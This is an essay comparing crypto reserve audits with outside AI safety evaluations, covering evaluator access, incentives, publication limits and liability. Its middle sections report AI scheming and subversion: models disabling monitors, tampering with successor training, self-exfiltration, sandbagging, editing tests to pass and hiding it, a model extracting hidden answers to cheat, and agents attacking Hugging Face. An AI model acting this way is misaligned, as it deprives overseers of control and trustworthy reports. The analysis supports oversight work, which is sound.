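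Apollo Research's July 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol fits this definition. Apollo found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. This finding is useful, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI was properly supervising its own agents. That same summer, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

Gap 2 is that a report covers only one moment. An AI evaluation covers one version of a model, and the company may keep training the model after the evaluators get their copy. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and recommended against deploying it. Apollo later compared that version with the released one. According to Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, the released model schemed about half as often when the prompt neither gave it a goal nor pushed it towards one. When the prompt pushed it strongly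 towards a goal, Apollo found no significant difference.

In this case the later version was better, at least in one setting, but more training could also have made it worse, and nobody can tell which without testing again. OpenAI partly solved this problem for its 2025 model o3 by giving evaluators both early checkpoints and final release candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025).

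Evaluators are also often short of time. Some have had more than 20 working days with a model before its release, some less than a week, and some no access at all. In a week they can run the tests they already have, but they have little time to design new ones for that model or to repeat a test that gave a strange result.

Mazars looked only at Binance's bitcoin, and AI evaluators also examine only selected risks or parts of training (gap 3). Apollo Research lists strategic deception, scheming and sabotage among the risks it tested for in GPT-5.6 Sol. Its list for Muse Spark, a Meta model it tested in May, adds sandbagging and self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control. How well the two results can be compared depends on how far the tests overlap. Neither list includes help with biological weapons, a risk that other evaluators may test.

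METR's focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run is narrow in a different way. A smaller run could teach a model worse habits if the program that grades its answers is easier to fool. The largest run is still probably a sensible place to start, because a small nonprofit can't read the records of every run. METR can at least decide for itself where to look within that run, while Mazars carried out a fixed list of steps.

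### What evaluators and readers take on trust

TrueUSD's accountants repeated the issuer's description of a risky fund, and AI evaluators also depend on facts the company supplies (gap 4). In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, asked companies who had tested their models. OpenAI named the US and UK AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs. Anyone can check that answer by asking the evaluators, but outsiders would find it much harder to check an answer about how often staff ignore a monitor's warnings.

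Working inside the company helps but doesn't remove the problem, because Apollo sometimes needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before it can publish what employees say. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to Apollo's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes. The refusal would then be evidence in itself, much like a company's refusal to sign a representation letter for its auditor.

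Companies also describe safeguards that no outsider has tested in their final form (gap 5). Britain's AI Security Institute got around GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, but then could not properly test OpenAI's fix. Other tests lower the safeguards on purpose. In August, OpenAI (2026) explained that some outside cybersecurity evaluations do this to measure what a model is capable of, and do not show how the public version ordinarily behaves. This is a good way to find out how much damage a model could do, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards would stop a customer from doing it.

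In the same statement, OpenAI disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which model activity went beyond the intended limits of a test. Evaluators' own controls can therefore fail, and someone needs to test those controls too.

Finally, readers often learn the results from the company or the press (gap 6). OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". OpenAI judges what is relevant, so if a card doesn't mention a problem, readers can't tell whether the evaluators found none or OpenAI left it out. Apollo reduces this risk by publishing its own summaries.

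Even an accurate summary can be easy to misread. Apollo's finding on GPT-5.6 Sol compares it with other models, and a hurried reader could take it to mean that the model is safe. Suppose that each new model can be 10% riskier than the one before it without counting as substantially riskier. After ten releases, the risk could be 2.6 times as high:

**1.1^10 ≈ 2.6**

Keeping an old model in the comparison would reveal this drift.

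Journalists add to the confusion, as they did with Binance. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) calls Apollo's pilot an audit, although Apollo calls it an evaluation and OpenAI calls it an assessment. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Apollo was checking whether models could secretly act against users, but Apollo is checking whether they act against their developers.

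### What if Apollo confirmed all four claims?

Apollo's planned work at OpenAI is the clearest example of how much an evaluation could show, because Apollo set out in advance what it wants to establish. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) is about whether models ever try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control, for example by disabling a monitor or tampering with the next model's training data. Apollo argues that developers can safely continue only if they can confidently make four claims about subversion.

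OpenAI adopted these claims in November with two changes that make them easier to meet. Apollo's second claim was that strong tests suggest the model has no tendency towards subversion, while OpenAI's is only that such tests "do not elicit" it. In accounting terms, Apollo's version is an opinion and OpenAI's is a list of results. Apollo's fourth claim was that subversive reasoning "would be detected", while OpenAI's is that it would be "detectable". A theft recorded on camera is detectable, but it is detected only if someone watches the recording. Apollo also used "detectable" when it announced the pilot, so it seems to have accepted this change.

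**Training did not reward subversion.** Suppose a model is learning to write code and gets a point whenever its program passes a set of tests. If it can edit the tests, it can earn the point without solving the problem. If a monitor takes points away for editing the tests, the model may also learn to hide what it did. A favorable answer would mean Apollo had looked for such incentives and found none. Apollo could still have missed one, or the model could have picked up the behavior in a part of training that Apollo did not examine.

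A finding that strong tests do not elicit bad behavior from a model is only as reliable as the tests, and a model that recognizes a test may behave well only until the test ends.

**Models have not attempted it in internal use.** OpenAI's staff and agents produce far more records than six people can read, so Apollo would have to sample or search them. Suppose Apollo picks n sessions at random and would recognize a fraction d of any attempts in them. If attempts occur in a share p of all sessions, the chance of finding none is (1 − p × d)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about:

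**3 ÷ (n × d)**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Apollo read 10,000 sessions chosen at random from a million at OpenAI. If it could recognize every attempt and found none, it could be 95% confident that attempts occurred in fewer than 0.03% of sessions, which would still allow for about 300 attempts. If it could recognize only half of them, there could have been about 600. A targeted search should do better than random sampling. In the first stage of the pilot, OpenAI promised access to behavior that its monitors had already flagged, and that would be a good place to start.

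**The reasoning behind it would be detectable.** The third answer depends on this one, because a clean record is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed an attempt. An evaluator can test the monitors by planting fake attempts and counting how many they catch. But it can plant only the kinds of attempts people have already thought of, and a capable model may find others.

Four favorable answers would be stronger evidence than a test of the finished model. Apollo would have looked for a cause in training, for the behavior in tests and for traces in daily use, and it would have reason to think that such traces would be visible. All four answers could still be wrong, but if OpenAI's models were regularly working against the company, at least one answer would probably reveal it.

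The four answers would leave other dangers unexamined. A model that never resists its developer can still help a customer plan an attack, and none of the claims covers the safeguards against that. Nor do they cover theft of the model or how OpenAI's staff respond to an alarm. An agent might break into another company's computers because that is the quickest way to finish its task. This would count as subversion only if the agent also undermined OpenAI's control over it. The answers would apply only to the models that Apollo examined during its four months, not to the next one OpenAI trains.

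### How much can Apollo see?

OpenAI gives each assessor the access it thinks the task requires. For the first stage of Apollo's work, this includes computing power for Apollo's own tests and records of changes OpenAI made to the training, according to Mowshowitz. This is far more than evaluators get for an ordinary test before release. But OpenAI promised only "selected" models and "relevant" training data, which leaves a lot to its judgement.

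Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reported. An employee who isn't on the approved list therefore can't raise a concern with Apollo in private. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

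None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Von Arx. These could be valuable because they show what staff told each other at the time, rather than what they prepared for an outsider. An internal chat helped US regulators learn how loosely Tether tracked its bank balances. OpenAI has reason to be careful, since its messages probably contain trade secrets and security details. But it could let evaluators search certain channels on company computers, or request the messages about a particular incident.

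OpenAI says in its defense that no standards exist yet and that access will deepen. This is partly fair, because some company has to go first. But a company doesn't need a standard to let an evaluator talk to its staff, and Sam Altman had already promised "employee-like access" in September without one. OpenAI also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and can get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally.

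The agreements do let evaluators describe their limits. Transluce will publish which extra access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected Transluce's conclusions. Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the conditions of its work, and calls it essential to the pilot. This is better than Mazars' disclaimer that further procedures might have revealed other matters, because readers will learn what access the company refused.

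In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a mischaracterization of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. According to Faisal, Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking. Nightingale argued in a memo that OpenAI was offering less access than it had announced, and too little to assess the four claims.

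Nightingale's memo is not independent support for Von Arx's earlier criticism, since she founded the group. Chen's reply also doesn't make clear how much access OpenAI did intend to give. But if Meinke is right, Apollo could at best confirm part of the first claim for one model. It could say little about internal use or detection, and a reader who remembered the November announcement might assume it had checked all four claims. EconoTimes reported that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. In September, Apollo had warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions.

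### METR's report on four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, had a wider scope. The participants were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, four of the six companies that later signed the White House accord. METR studied the risk that AI agents would intentionally cause harm inside the companies that built them. It grouped six main findings under means, motive and opportunity, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Means are the harmful things an agent could do, motive is why it might try, and opportunity is whether it would get the chance.

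This division is useful because a company can be safe for different reasons. Weak monitoring matters less if the company's agents lack the means to do serious harm, but it could be dangerous if they have the means and the company relies on monitoring to stop them. Evaluators can't tell which is the case by testing only the model.

METR received unpublished information that let it examine the companies' practices as well as their models. The report's most general conclusion is that, for many risks, how a company supervises and restricts a model matters as much as what the model is like. Apollo Research cites this conclusion in its own case for embedded evaluators.

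METR's report focused on agents acting on their own inside a company, so it doesn't show how well companies prevent customers from misusing their models. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, about two months before publication. That is a long time in AI development, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the report came out.

The companies had to approve any confidential facts in the report, but METR stated that, except where noted, it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This is a stronger assurance than readers of the reserve reports received, but METR can't vouch for what a company never showed it. To check the companies' accounts of their monitoring, METR would have to test the monitors from inside each company, as it has started to do at OpenAI.

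### The six gaps compared

| Gap | Reserve reports | AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Only part of the picture | Mazars compared Binance's bitcoin with what it owed customers, but not with its other debts. | Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but not how OpenAI supervised its agents. |
| 2. One moment | Friedman checked Tether's bank balance on a single evening. | Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, and the released version behaved differently in some tests. |
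| 3. Selected subjects | Tether's law firm did not examine Bitfinex, its sister company. | METR is assessing only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. |
| 4. Facts from the company | TrueUSD's accountants repeated the issuer's description of its investments. | Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation to publish what employees tell it, unless it can establish the facts itself. |
| 5. Untested controls | No examiner assessed the controls that let Tether's managers send its reserves to Bitfinex. | Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. |
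| 6. Presentation | Binance's chief executive called its reserves "audited". | OpenAI decides which outside findings are relevant enough for its system cards. |

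## Does it matter that the company chooses, pays and edits its examiner?

A hurried or unskilled examiner can leave any of the six gaps. But the company can also push an examiner to leave them, because it usually picks the examiner, often pays it and may have the right to edit its report. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in auditing and product certification, and they disagree about how much the market corrects it.

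### Why reputation should keep examiners honest

In *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981), the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo split audit quality into the chance that the auditor finds a problem and the chance that it then reports the problem. The chance of reporting depends on what the auditor has to lose.

A simplified version of her argument goes as follows. An auditor has n equally profitable clients and discovers that one of them is hiding a loss. If it reports the loss, that client leaves and n − 1 remain. If it keeps quiet, it keeps all n clients, unless someone exposes it, in which case it loses them all. If the chance of exposure is c, keeping quiet pays only when:

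**(1 − c) × n > n − 1, or c < 1/n**

An auditor with 100 clients should report the loss if the chance of exposure is above 1%, while one with four clients can profit from silence if the chance is below 25%. DeAngelo concluded that large auditors have more reason to be honest.

Armanino's exit from crypto fits this theory, since it earned little from the work and had the whole firm's reputation to protect. The case of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, fits less well. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts even though Enron provided under 1% of the firm's revenue. The partners who handled Enron depended on it far more than the firm did.

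The theory is less reassuring about AI evaluators because there are only a handful of frontier AI companies. If an evaluator works with four of them, losing one would hurt it more than losing one client would hurt an accounting firm with many.

Even if examiners are weak, customers might protect themselves by distrusting companies that disclose nothing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981. Suppose ten exchanges hold 10%, 20%, and so on up to 100% of what they owe. If all of them stay silent, customers assume each holds the average, 55%, so the exchange with 100% gains by proving it. The average of the remaining nine is then 50%, so the one with 90% gains by proving that. This continues until only the exchange with 10% has nothing to gain from disclosing, and customers assume that a silent exchange holds 10%.

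This requires that disclosure is cheap and checkable, and that customers know what a company could have disclosed and are suspicious enough when it doesn't. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), people who received no information guessed, on average, that the result was better than it was. A limited report makes suspicion even harder, because the company has disclosed something.

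### How a certifier can profit by revealing little

Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) shows that buyers' suspicion of sellers without certificates can itself make certificates uninformative. Suppose sellers have items with values spread evenly from $0 to $100, and only the seller knows what each item is worth.

1. With no certifier, every item sells for the average, $50.
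2. A single certifier opens for business. It charges $49 and promises to confirm that it has examined an item, but to reveal nothing else.
3. Buyers now assume that an item without a certificate is worthless, since its seller must have had a reason to avoid the examination.
4. Every seller therefore pays. Even the owner of a $90 item prefers $50 minus the fee to nothing.
5. Since every item has a certificate, the certificate tells buyers nothing. They still pay $50, and the certifier keeps $49 of it.

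If the certifier instead published each item's exact value, its most profitable fee would be $25. Only sellers of items worth more than $50 would pay it, and the rest would sell without a certificate for $25, the average value of the lower half. The certifier would earn an average of $12.50 per seller, including those who don't pay, which is about a quarter of what it earns by revealing nothing.

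Nobody lies or takes a bribe in this model. If some items have negative value, the certifier reveals only that an item meets a minimum standard. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

The model doesn't match AI evaluation exactly. Lizzeri's certifier sets its own terms, while AI companies negotiate terms with their evaluators, and a nonprofit evaluator isn't trying to maximize its fees. But the White House accord may create something like the third step. A signatory that fails to hire an auditor by 31 December will look worse than the others, whatever the auditors later reveal, so each company needs an auditor's name more urgently than an informative report.

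### What happened when Gujarat stopped letting factories choose

The best evidence on who should choose and pay the examiner comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report the readings to the regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They took 473 factories and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years, while the others continued as before. The new rules made four changes:

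- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards, which the study calls back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

Under the old system, many auditors reported false readings. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, when the true share was 59%. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit.

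Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they were more truthful at the factories that had not chosen them. This suggests that the incentives mattered more than individual auditors' character or skill.

The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. Better reports changed behavior partly because the regulator could punish offenders, even by closing a plant.

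The experiment changed selection, payment and checking together, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed, or whether central payment alone would fix an audit. The back-checks also relied on a second engineer being able to measure the same chimney a few weeks later and expect a similar reading. AI evaluators rarely have such an easy way to check each other.

### Who pays for a bond rating

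The effect of payment is easier to isolate in credit ratings. Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They used to charge investors, but Moody's switched to charging borrowers in the early 1970s, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' grades for the same bonds before and after S&P switched.

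When investors paid S&P and borrowers paid Moody's, S&P's grades were lower. The difference disappeared once borrowers paid S&P too. S&P raised its grades only on bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where it had the most to gain from pleasing the borrower. The higher grades weren't necessarily wrong, since S&P may have been too harsh before. But better analysis wouldn't easily explain why the increases favored the most lucrative clients.

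### Who picks and pays AI evaluators

AI companies choose their own evaluators, though they don't always pay them.

| Evaluator | Who decided on its involvement | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic and OpenAI | Each company, by agreement with METR | Donors, while the companies supply free access and computing credits |
| Faculty, Accenture's AI business, at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
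| Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's general policy is to offer payment, which some evaluators decline |
| UK AI Security Institute | Each company decides whether to submit a model | The British government |

A company can choose good examiners. Mowshowitz called OpenAI's four assessors good picks and credible partners. But a company can also refuse a particular examiner. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to the UK institute. Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that OpenAI might also hold back a model, and that Anthropic had now declined twice in a month. The institute did later test an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. Still, although it is a government examiner with its own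 budget, it could test models only when the companies let it.

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors direct payment, free use of its models, or both, and promises that no payment depends on the results. This rules out paying for a favorable result, but an evaluator may still worry that a harsh report will lose it the next contract, which is the pressure DeAngelo described.

Anthropic has been fairly open about the same problem. It pays Accenture, a large consulting firm, to place evaluators inside Anthropic, but said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026).

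Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, which gives it some protection. But it will recover its large investment more easily if AI companies keep buying evaluations, and much of its ordinary business is helping clients deploy AI. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out criteria for independence, including that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. Accenture can probably meet those criteria and still have good commercial reasons to stay on friendly terms with Anthropic.

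### Refusing payment doesn't remove dependence

METR has gone further than most to avoid financial ties, and accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and model evaluations. According to its description of its finances, it is funded by foundations and individual donors and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But it uses a significant quantity of free tokens, the units companies use to measure model usage, for its evaluations and its own research and engineering.

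The tokens have a cash value, but access matters more, because METR can't buy it elsewhere. METR lists 15 model evaluations since March 2023, and companies took part in 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR can also test some commercial models after release without the developer's help, but it can't see unreleased models, internal monitors or training records unless the company agrees.

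The effects were visible in METR's Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR explained in a footnote that its work relied on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had influenced the exercise's design and some of its own judgement calls. It objected to redactions only when they seemed quite important. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

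Every doubtful case seems to have gone in the companies' favor, which is worrying even though each of these choices is defensible on its own and careful auditors also drop weak claims. METR deserves credit for admitting this, and it stands by its conclusions.

METR also let each company withdraw silently at any point before that company approved the use of its confidential information. This undermines the protection that Grossman and Milgrom described, since readers can't become suspicious of a withdrawal they never hear about. The offer may have been necessary to persuade four rivals to take part in a first attempt, but if a later exercise used the same terms, readers wouldn't know why a company was missing.

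Dependence on access could matter most where the evidence is ambiguous. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long it takes a human) that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated those attempts:

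| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR published all three figures and called none of them robust. An evaluator that wanted to please the company could have published only the most convenient one without writing anything false. A simple back-check could not have proved bias, because the disagreement is about what to count.

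There is good evidence that METR still criticizes companies that give it access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI automating research and development, and found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low. In October, its *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) described several ways an agent could avoid OpenAI's monitors. Both companies continued to work with METR afterwards. That is encouraging, though they were under intense public pressure to accept outside evaluators, and dropping a well-known critic would have looked bad.

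### What OpenAI's contracts allow evaluators to publish

An evaluator may reach an honest conclusion but be unable to publish it. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with pre-release testers. Testers may use their work in academic publications, but they must first submit it to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing". OpenAI said it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

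The unusually broad definition of confidential information covers unreleased models, their outputs, and any work the tester creates by using them. If a tester finds that an unreleased model can help design a pathogen, that finding is OpenAI's confidential information. Under one of the excerpts, results from a version OpenAI has since released to the public are not confidential, and most other confidentiality duties end after two years, except those covering trade secrets. These exceptions help researchers more than they help the public, who need to know about a dangerous model before its release.

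OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would look only for confidential material and would not judge its conclusions, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But it warned readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and told them not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

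That right extended to evidence METR used to reach its conclusions. Because its own measurements were uncertain, METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model could not fully automate AI research. Its more reassuring remarks about OpenAI's ability to detect misbehavior relied partly on internal incidents OpenAI had described to it. A stricter legal department at OpenAI could have enforced the right over any of this evidence that wasn't yet public.

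A company's comments can also change a report even if the company has no formal veto. In August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The investigators had spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had access to more than a thousand records of what the agents did. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing its comments. They stated that, apart from omissions marked in the text, they had left out nothing that mattered to their conclusions. Responding to comments often makes a report more accurate, but readers who haven't seen the earlier draft can't tell whether a change corrected an error or just satisfied the company.

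### The negotiations of October 2026

In September, Anthropic's Amodei said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, based on two people familiar with the subsequent contract talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

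One worry was that evaluators working inside one company could carry its secrets to another. The measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and forbidding evaluators to work at two companies at the same time. Observation could make employees reluctant to speak freely, and the ban would make each evaluator more dependent on a single client.

The same two people said that both companies were still asking for strict control on 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, findings and publications, though it kept the right to approve reports from new ones while they learned how its models worked.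 OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential details and let evaluators disclose that it had made large cuts.

Anthropic's exception for new evaluators is understandable, since they are more likely to make mistakes. But it gives the company the most control over the evaluators who have the least reputation to protect and most need a big first client.

Anthropic announced its terms with METR two days after the Reuters story. It gave up any veto over publication, but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). These terms are clearly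 better than those for GPT-5.6 Sol, since Anthropic can't suppress a conclusion just because it rests on non-public information.

Even so, readers may see little of the evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. This was a broader right than the one Anthropic had just announced, perhaps because METR had begun the work under an earlier agreement. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

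Financial auditors don't publish their clients' contracts or bank letters either. Readers accept their opinions partly because auditors follow common standards and PCAOB inspectors can ask to see the files behind an opinion. No inspector can do the same for METR's assessment. METR also acknowledged that the evidence was open to several interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it.

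Apollo's November agreement with OpenAI has similar terms. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

The rule for what employees say is stricter, because OpenAI must formally attest to it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff switched off a monitor for a week. If the monitor's records show the gap, Apollo doesn't need OpenAI to confirm it. If there are no records and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can't publish it. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors and honest mistakes, but it gives the company the most control over facts for which employees' accounts are the only evidence.

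### The companies' case for secrecy

AI companies have real secrets to protect. *Position* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what a developer might want to keep private and why. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, cost a great deal to produce, and a thief could run the model without any of the company's controls. Better architectures are also valuable because, by one estimate, they halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Training data may contain private information about users.

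Keeping some information secret also protects the public, because a detailed account of a model's safeguards could help someone get around them. Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see the information and publish reasoned conclusions about it.

Evaluators can also leak information. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

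Bucknall and colleagues describe an overlap between what the developer wants to keep private and what the evaluator needs to know. In practice the overlap is large, so a company can't withhold all its secrets without affecting the evaluation. For example, how a company trained a model is valuable to competitors, but Apollo also needs to know it to judge whether training rewarded subversion. One person with experience of past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps lead to arguments and redactions.

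Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If a company sees the questions in advance, it may train its model on them, even by accident, and the results will then look better than they should. Bucknall and colleagues note that this is hard to prevent when the evaluator has to run its tests through the company's own systems. They suggest that cryptography and special hardware might help each side keep its secrets.

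The companies' arguments support removing particular details, with a note on what is missing, and the more recent agreements have moved in that direction. The arguments don't justify letting a company approve an evaluator's conclusions. An evaluator can report, for example, that a monitor missed a third of planted attacks without explaining how to evade the monitor.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

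Publication rights are of little use if employees are afraid to talk to evaluators. On 9 October 2026, during the negotiations, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

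The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

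Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's policies allowed. Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can have good reasons to tell an evaluator something and still break a legitimate rule, for example by sending trade secrets over an insecure channel. A company can also enforce such a rule more harshly against people who embarrass it.

Whoever was right, an OpenAI employee who notices a problem now has reason to fear telling an evaluator, because three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that, by Korbak's account, involved contact with one. Clear rules could reduce that fear. OpenAI's November agreements tell approved staff that they may talk to Apollo, but they offer less to everyone else, who can't approach Apollo in private.

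Anthropic has been more open with METR. According to Сизов, it encourages its employees to share information with METR's six embedded researchers as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. Employees may still hesitate to criticize the company to an outsider, but they don't first have to find out whether they're allowed to talk.

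## Who is liable when an assurance proves wrong?

The threat of a lawsuit can keep examiners careful even if the company they examine chooses and pays them. In the United States, an accountant who does careless work is liable mainly to the client, under their contract. Lenders, investors and depositors who relied on the report can sometimes sue too, within limits that courts have disputed for almost a century. No court appears to have applied these rules to an evaluator of AI models, so the liability of AI evaluators can only be inferred from cases about accountants.

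### Whom does an accountant answer to?

In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern, a rubber importer. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, but the company was insolvent. An employee had added $706,843 of invented sales to the ledger by hand, and the auditors included them without checking the invoices, which had no shipping numbers. Ultramares, a finance company, lent Stern money after seeing one of the 32 certified copies the auditors had supplied. When Stern went bankrupt, Ultramares sued the auditors.

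In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court agreed that a jury could find the audit careless. But nobody had told the auditors that Ultramares would rely on it. He reasoned that if they owed a duty of care to every such reader, one mistake could expose them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". They could still be liable to outsiders for fraud, which includes claiming knowledge they did not have.

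Cardozo contrasted this with an earlier case, in which a seller of beans asked a public weigher to certify the weight for a particular buyer. The weigher had to pay for the error because the purpose of the job was to inform that buyer.

Many courts have since chosen a middle course, section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US law. Lucas (1992), in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co*, adopted it for California. Under this rule, a careless accountant is liable to outsiders only if they meet two conditions:

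- They belong to a limited group that the accountant means to inform, or knows that the client means to inform.
- They lose money in the transaction that the accountant knew the report was for, or in a very similar one.

Suppose a storage company tells its accountant that it needs an audit to get a $50,000 bank loan. If the accountant does the audit carelessly, it is liable to whichever bank makes the loan, even if nobody named that bank in advance. If the company and the accountant agreed that only one named bank would see the report, other lenders can't sue. If the company ordered its usual annual audit, no lender can sue for carelessness, even though accountants know that lenders read audits.

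The California case concerned Osborne Computer, which went bankrupt in 1983. Its auditor, Arthur Young, had approved accounts showing a profit of $69,000 for 1982. The investors' expert said the company had actually lost more than $3 million, and a jury awarded the investors about $4.3 million for negligence. The court reversed the award. Lucas argued that the client, not the auditor, is mainly responsible for its accounts, and that investors can protect themselves, for instance by commissioning their own audit.

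The second argument works for the investors in Osborne, who were mostly insiders and venture capitalists, but badly for someone with $2,000 on a crypto exchange, who can't hire an accountant to inspect it. Lucas distinguished investors from the "presumptively powerless consumer" who buys a faulty product. A court might therefore be more generous to depositors, but they would have to persuade it to go beyond the rule Lucas adopted.

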